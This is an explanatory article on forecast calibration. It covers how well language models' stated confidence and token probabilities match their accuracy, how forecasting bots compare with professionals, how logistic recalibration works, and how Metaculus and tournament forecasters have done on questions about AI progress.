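In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues instead asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and to state the probability that each answer was correct. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. There were 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

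Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. Guessing at random and stating a 25% probability each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The skill column in the table below uses the Brier skill score from the first section to show how much a model's stated probabilities improved on using its overall accuracy as the probability for every answer.

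| | Brier score | Accuracy | Score from repeating own accuracy | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 44% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.143 | 28% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.208 | 50% | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.247 | −48% | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score. Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's probabilities better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini's smoothed calibration error was 0.115 and Claude's was 0.059. Ranking models by Brier score therefore does not rank them by calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score to name the best-calibrated model.

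The exact order at the top is uncertain. The top two models' binned errors are much closer together than their smoothed errors, and with ten bins and 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of up to about 0.07 by chance. Running each model three times doesn't triple the evidence, because the questions were the same. Flash-Lite's error of 0.344 is too large to be explained by chance. Its curve was nearly flat, so its stated confidence was little guide to whether an answer was right. It was also one of the newest models in the test but did worse than Google's previous generation.

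**Stated confidence and token probabilities.** A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two in five small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models got 16% to 29% of questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probabilities in all five models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibration error was 0.625 for stated confidence and 0.085 for token probabilities. On four easier tests, this difference was usually near zero or reversed, so the result applies to small models on hard questions, not to language models in general.

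Some of a language model's token probability goes to words that are not valid answers. Researchers can exclude this portion and rescale the rest, or use the raw figures. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In one case, the error was 0.891 with the raw figures and 0.066 with the rescaled ones.

Larger and newer models may be different. Hsiao had language models judge the quality of texts and compared their scores with human ratings. With the GPT-5 generation, stated confidence became a better guide than token probabilities on texts whose quality was a matter of taste, though that test measured agreement with people rather than calibration. Hsiao also told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and asked them to argue both sides before deciding. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on factual judgements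 from 8.9% to 3.8%, so the results of such tests depend partly on how the request is worded.

Temperature scaling sometimes improves the calibration of language models only a little. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, asked Llama-3-8B whether its solutions to mathematics problems were correct and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. Scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.496 to 0.384. Much of the remaining error arose because, with only two options, a higher temperature moves a probability towards 50% but never past it. The model solved 13% of the problems, so any confidence that started above 50% stayed far too high.

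Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial questions and words in books but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts, so pooling its answers partly cancels out these errors.

Calibration can also differ between languages. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) studied probes, which are simple statistical models that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether it will answer correctly. They used 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 72% of the test problems in English and 15% in Swahili. A probe trained only on English had an average calibration error of 0.125 in the other nine languages, because the same predicted probability went with different success rates in different languages. Spreading the same number of training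 examples over all ten languages cut the error to 0.043. The English probe still ranked problems by difficulty nearly as well, so the loss was mostly in calibration. These are errors in a probe's predictions, not in confidence that the model itself stated.

### Bots that forecast real events

A model can't have already seen the answers to questions about the future, but the samples are again small. In the third quarter of 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest for 55 bots, most of them built on language models, and had ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. On 113 questions, it then compared the professionals' median forecast with the median forecast of the nine-bot team that had done best on other questions. The professionals were significantly more accurate.

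Metaculus also plotted calibration curves for the bots and the professionals, with the forecasts in five groups. The bots' curve was noticeably below the diagonal, and events they put at 29% happened 12% of the time. In the professionals' highest group, the forecast was 83% and the events happened 72% of the time. In their lowest group, the forecast was 2% and none of the events happened. Each point represents only about 23 questions. At a forecast of 29%, a calibrated forecaster would see 12% or fewer of the events happen about one time in 15 by chance, and the professionals' gap at 83% is well within the normal range. The evidence that the bots were poorly calibrated therefore comes more from the whole curve than from any one point. Some of the questions were also about the same thing, such as the total value of all cryptocurrencies, which further weakens the evidence.

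The bots had less resolution too. Their average forecast was 21 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 36 points for the professionals.

**Logistic recalibration.** Metaculus noted that a simple adjustment could correct much of the bots' bias, for example by lowering 30% to 20%. The usual tool is logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, which turns a forecast p into a corrected forecast q:

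ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

The number b moves every forecast in the same direction. The number a moves them away from 50% if it is greater than 1 and towards 50% if it is less than 1. When b is zero, this is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

Changing a and changing b can have similar effects on a forecast of 30% but opposite effects on one of 70%. Setting b to −0.54 and leaving a at 1 changes 30% to 20% and 70% to 58%. Setting a to 1.73 and b to zero changes 30% to 19% and 70% to 81%. The second adjustment would have made the bots' forecasts less accurate on the five questions where they did worst against the professionals, because they had forecast between 70% and 75% on all five and none of the events happened.

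Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, nevertheless found that moving forecasts away from 50% helped their own system. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, combines ten language-model forecasts, each based on its own news search. They say language models hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, using a = 1.73 and b = 0 improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They took this value of a from earlier research instead of fitting it to the questions. When they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104.

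Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from training on human preferences, but they didn't test this. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with evidence that the same kind of training makes models too confident in their answers to exam questions. Their own results suggest that combining forecasts may be part of the cause. When they applied the correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, the best value of a was 1.72, which means these forecasts also needed moving away from 50%. Each forecaster may have only some of the evidence, which would make the combined forecast too cautious. The bots' best value was higher, at 2.27, so language models may also add some hedging of their own.

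**Bots against people and markets.** On those 498 questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, statistically indistinguishable from the AIA Forecaster's 0.1076. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.1221, and the median of a public survey scored 0.1451. The AIA Forecaster was still slightly ahead when Alur and colleagues applied the best correction to the superforecasters as well. On 322 questions from one prediction market, with forecasts at five dates for each, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. An average of the two did better than either alone.

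By 2025, the best bots had caught up with expert forecasters on one test but still trailed an active market. Both comparisons involve models older than those of 2026. Both also measure overall accuracy, so equal Brier scores do not mean that the bots and the superforecasters were equally well calibrated.

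## Track records on questions about AI

Forecasting platforms also collect forecasts about AI, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. Once the outcome is known, the platform "resolves" the question by declaring it, and can then score the forecasts. In March 2023 a critic looked up the Metaculus community's record on questions in the category "artificial intelligence" and found an average Brier score of 0.237. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25, so the critic called the forecasts close to random.

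Metaculus (2023) replied in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* that the critic had counted only some of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's median forecast scored 0.207. Metaculus's adjusted forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. The critic had also found the adjusted forecast considerably better than the community's.

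### Was it near chance?

Metaculus compared its 0.207 with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and with 0.33, the expected score for picking probabilities at random. Weather forecasters would compare it with the score for always forecasting the base rate, which is harder to beat. According to the critic, about 37% of the AI questions in the smaller sample resolved yes, and always forecasting 37% would have scored 0.232. By this standard, a score of 0.237 shows no skill. Metaculus did not give the base rate for the 64 questions. If it was also 37%, the community improved on the base-rate score by about 11% and the adjusted forecast by about 22%. If it was below about 29%, always forecasting it would have scored better than the community.

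But nobody knows the base rate in advance. A calculation from April 2023 estimated it for each question from related questions that had resolved before that question opened. These estimates scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

With 64 questions, chance alone typically moves a score like this by roughly 0.02. The community beat 0.25 by about twice that amount, but it beat 0.232 by only about that amount. "Near chance" was therefore an unfair description of the adjusted forecast, while the evidence that the community's own forecast had skill was modest.

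### Was it calibrated?

Hard questions can produce a poor Brier score even when a forecaster is well calibrated. Metaculus pointed out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average when the true probability lies between 30% and 70%, and it suspected that AI questions are harder than most.

To check calibration directly, Metaculus drew a reliability diagram with a 50% confidence interval around each point. About half of the intervals crossed the diagonal, as they should if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Metaculus then ran a simulation in which each of the 64 questions resolved yes with the average probability the community had given it. In nearly a quarter of the runs, these perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207. Metaculus concluded that it had too little data to reject perfect calibration, but did not claim to have proved that the forecasts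 were perfectly calibrated.

That caution was right, because 64 questions are too few to reliably reveal large errors. If every forecast had been ten percentage points too high, a standard test comparing the average forecast with the share of questions that resolved yes would miss the error more than half the time.

The simulation is also blind to some errors. For a forecast p and an outcome o (1 or 0), the difference between the Brier score and the score that a calibrated forecaster should expect is

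(p − o)² − p(1 − p) = (o − p)(1 − 2p).

The factor (1 − 2p) is zero at 50%, so someone who always says 50% passes the test whatever happens. The factor is positive below 50% and negative above it, so if all the forecasts are too high, those below 50% score better than expected, those above 50% score worse, and the two effects can cancel.

A similar result had already appeared on Metaculus, whose reply directed readers to a July 2021 analysis of whether its forecasters expected too much AI progress. The analysis covered community forecasts on 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. Their Brier score was 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected under perfect calibration. But the forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, so few would happen only about 2.5%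 of the time. The questions were probably not independent, which makes the result less surprising, but the overall score did not show the gap. Assigning every question the base rate of 11 in 41 would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community.

### Scoring and checking numeric forecasts

Many questions about AI ask for a number, such as the top score on a benchmark at the end of a year. Forecasters on Metaculus answer with a whole probability distribution. After rescaling the range of possible answers to run from 0 to 1, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

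CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer will be at most x, and H(x) is 1 if the answer was at most x and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared difference between them is the Brier score of that yes-or-no forecast. The CRPS is the average of these Brier scores over all values of x, so lower is better. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the answer falls in the middle and 0.333 if it falls at either end.

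On 88 numeric AI questions, the community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for the even spread. Metaculus said its forecasters had done better on these than on the yes-or-no questions. The raw scores aren't enough to establish that, because a forecast without information also scores lower on numeric questions. The community's score was 44% better than the even spread's, compared with 17% better than 0.25 on the yes-or-no questions. But an even spread is easy to beat, because anyone who knows roughly where a benchmark stands today can rule out much of the range.

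The adjusted forecast had been clearly better than the community's on yes-or-no questions, but it scored slightly worse here, at 0.103. In the discussion of its reply, Metaculus said the community had been overconfident on the numeric questions it got most wrong, and that the adjustment made such forecasts even more extreme.

Like the Brier score, the CRPS mixes calibration with other qualities. A check of calibration alone uses the probability that each forecast placed below the actual answer. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance that a benchmark score would be below 70%, and the score was exactly 70%, this value is 0.9. For a calibrated forecaster, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many high values mean that the forecasts were too low. Too many values near both 0 and 1 mean overconfidence, because the answers fell in the tails of the forecasts too often. A plot of the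 share of values at or below each level should follow the diagonal, as in a reliability diagram.

### Errors that cancelled in a tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applies this check to 69 resolved questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto used the adjusted forecast when each question closed, and found no statistically significant departure from uniformity for all the questions together. With 69 answers, the usual version of this test rejects uniformity only when the curve is more than about 16 percentage points from the diagonal, so it would miss a fairly large bias.

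Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this error was not statistically significant. The difference between the benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, though there is some doubt about this for the economic questions.

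When the forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. The answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

In the discussion of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist who had co-written Metaculus's reply to the critic, asked whether the bias on benchmarks was a statistical artefact or would last. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had really underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought forecasters had probably begun to correct for it. He was less confident that the other biases were real. The largest errors in forecasts of computing power came from a rise in the price of graphics processors, which he attributed to supply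 problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

They also disagreed about accuracy. Prieto reported that about 70% of the forecasts gave the actual answer more probability than an even spread would have, and said Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance. Mühlbacher replied that this percentage is a poor measure of accuracy. A perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives most of its probability to totals near seven, and it beats an even spread over the eleven totals only two times in three. He also objected to using scores at closing to compare these questions with the rest of the site, because many of them closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for Metaculus.

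An earlier Metaculus series on AI, with 34 resolved questions, gave weak evidence of underconfidence. Prieto fitted the logistic recalibration described above to the 23 yes-or-no questions in the series. The result corresponds to a = 2.1, which means the forecasts should have been further from 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 (no change needed) to about 7.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

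Forecasters in other contests also expected too little progress on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

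The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
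|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent, because better language models raise all four scores together. Their joint probability could therefore be as high as the lowest of the four individual probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. If the results were independent, the joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. The results are still evidence against both groups' forecasts, but much weaker evidence than independence would imply.

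These figures are errors on selected questions, not a calibration curve. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen and slow trends that continued.

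People who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. It drew 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025, and some added a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the results:

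| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
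| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, so the last column may refer to the older figure.)

Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77.5%) contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. However, the ranges are for only seven outcomes. If 146 people each give a range for one benchmark score, their ranges are all checked against the same number, so even well-calibrated people could nearly all miss it. The last column therefore shows which outcomes surprised people most, but it is only weak evidence about calibration.

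Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. On Cybench, Epoch AI suspects that respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because those scores might suggest that their models were dangerous.

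Later comparisons show that some forecasters underestimated AI progress and others overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed story of very fast progress, was also too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. These comparisons measure the size of the forecasts' errors but not their calibration.

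### Why AI questions yield less evidence

Each curve for the American rain forecasts was based on thousands of cases, while the Metaculus dispute was about 64 questions. Those questions also provide less evidence than 64 independent ones would, because a single development can affect the answers to several AI questions. For example, OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best known score on SWE-Bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between questions, the 64 would provide only as much evidence as about nine independent ones.

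Another problem is that some questions resolve only when the event happens. Suppose forecasters answer 100 questions about when AI milestones will arrive, and correctly spread each milestone's probability evenly over the next 20 years. After five years, about 25 milestones will have arrived, all in the first quarter of the forecast range. Anyone who scores only those 25 will conclude that the forecasters badly underestimated progress, though they were perfectly calibrated.

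This problem arose in the July 2021 analysis of Metaculus. Of 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted. Including the unresolved questions suggested instead that events were happening later than predicted, because the community had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by then and only two of those five had. Questions with a fixed date, such as those in the 2025 survey, avoid this bias because they resolve whether or not the event happens.

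Long-range forecasts take years to resolve, even when they have fixed dates. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved questions, on any subject, with forecasts made five years before the outcome. Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy fell with longer horizons, but he mostly compared horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, which nobody can score for many years.

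Short-term accuracy has not so far shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The benchmark results from the 2025 survey also give little reason to prefer 2030, the respondents' median date for human-level AI, to a later date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for 2030, since respondents were about right on benchmarks, but it also reports that those who expected it later than 2030 did about as well in the survey.

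The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.
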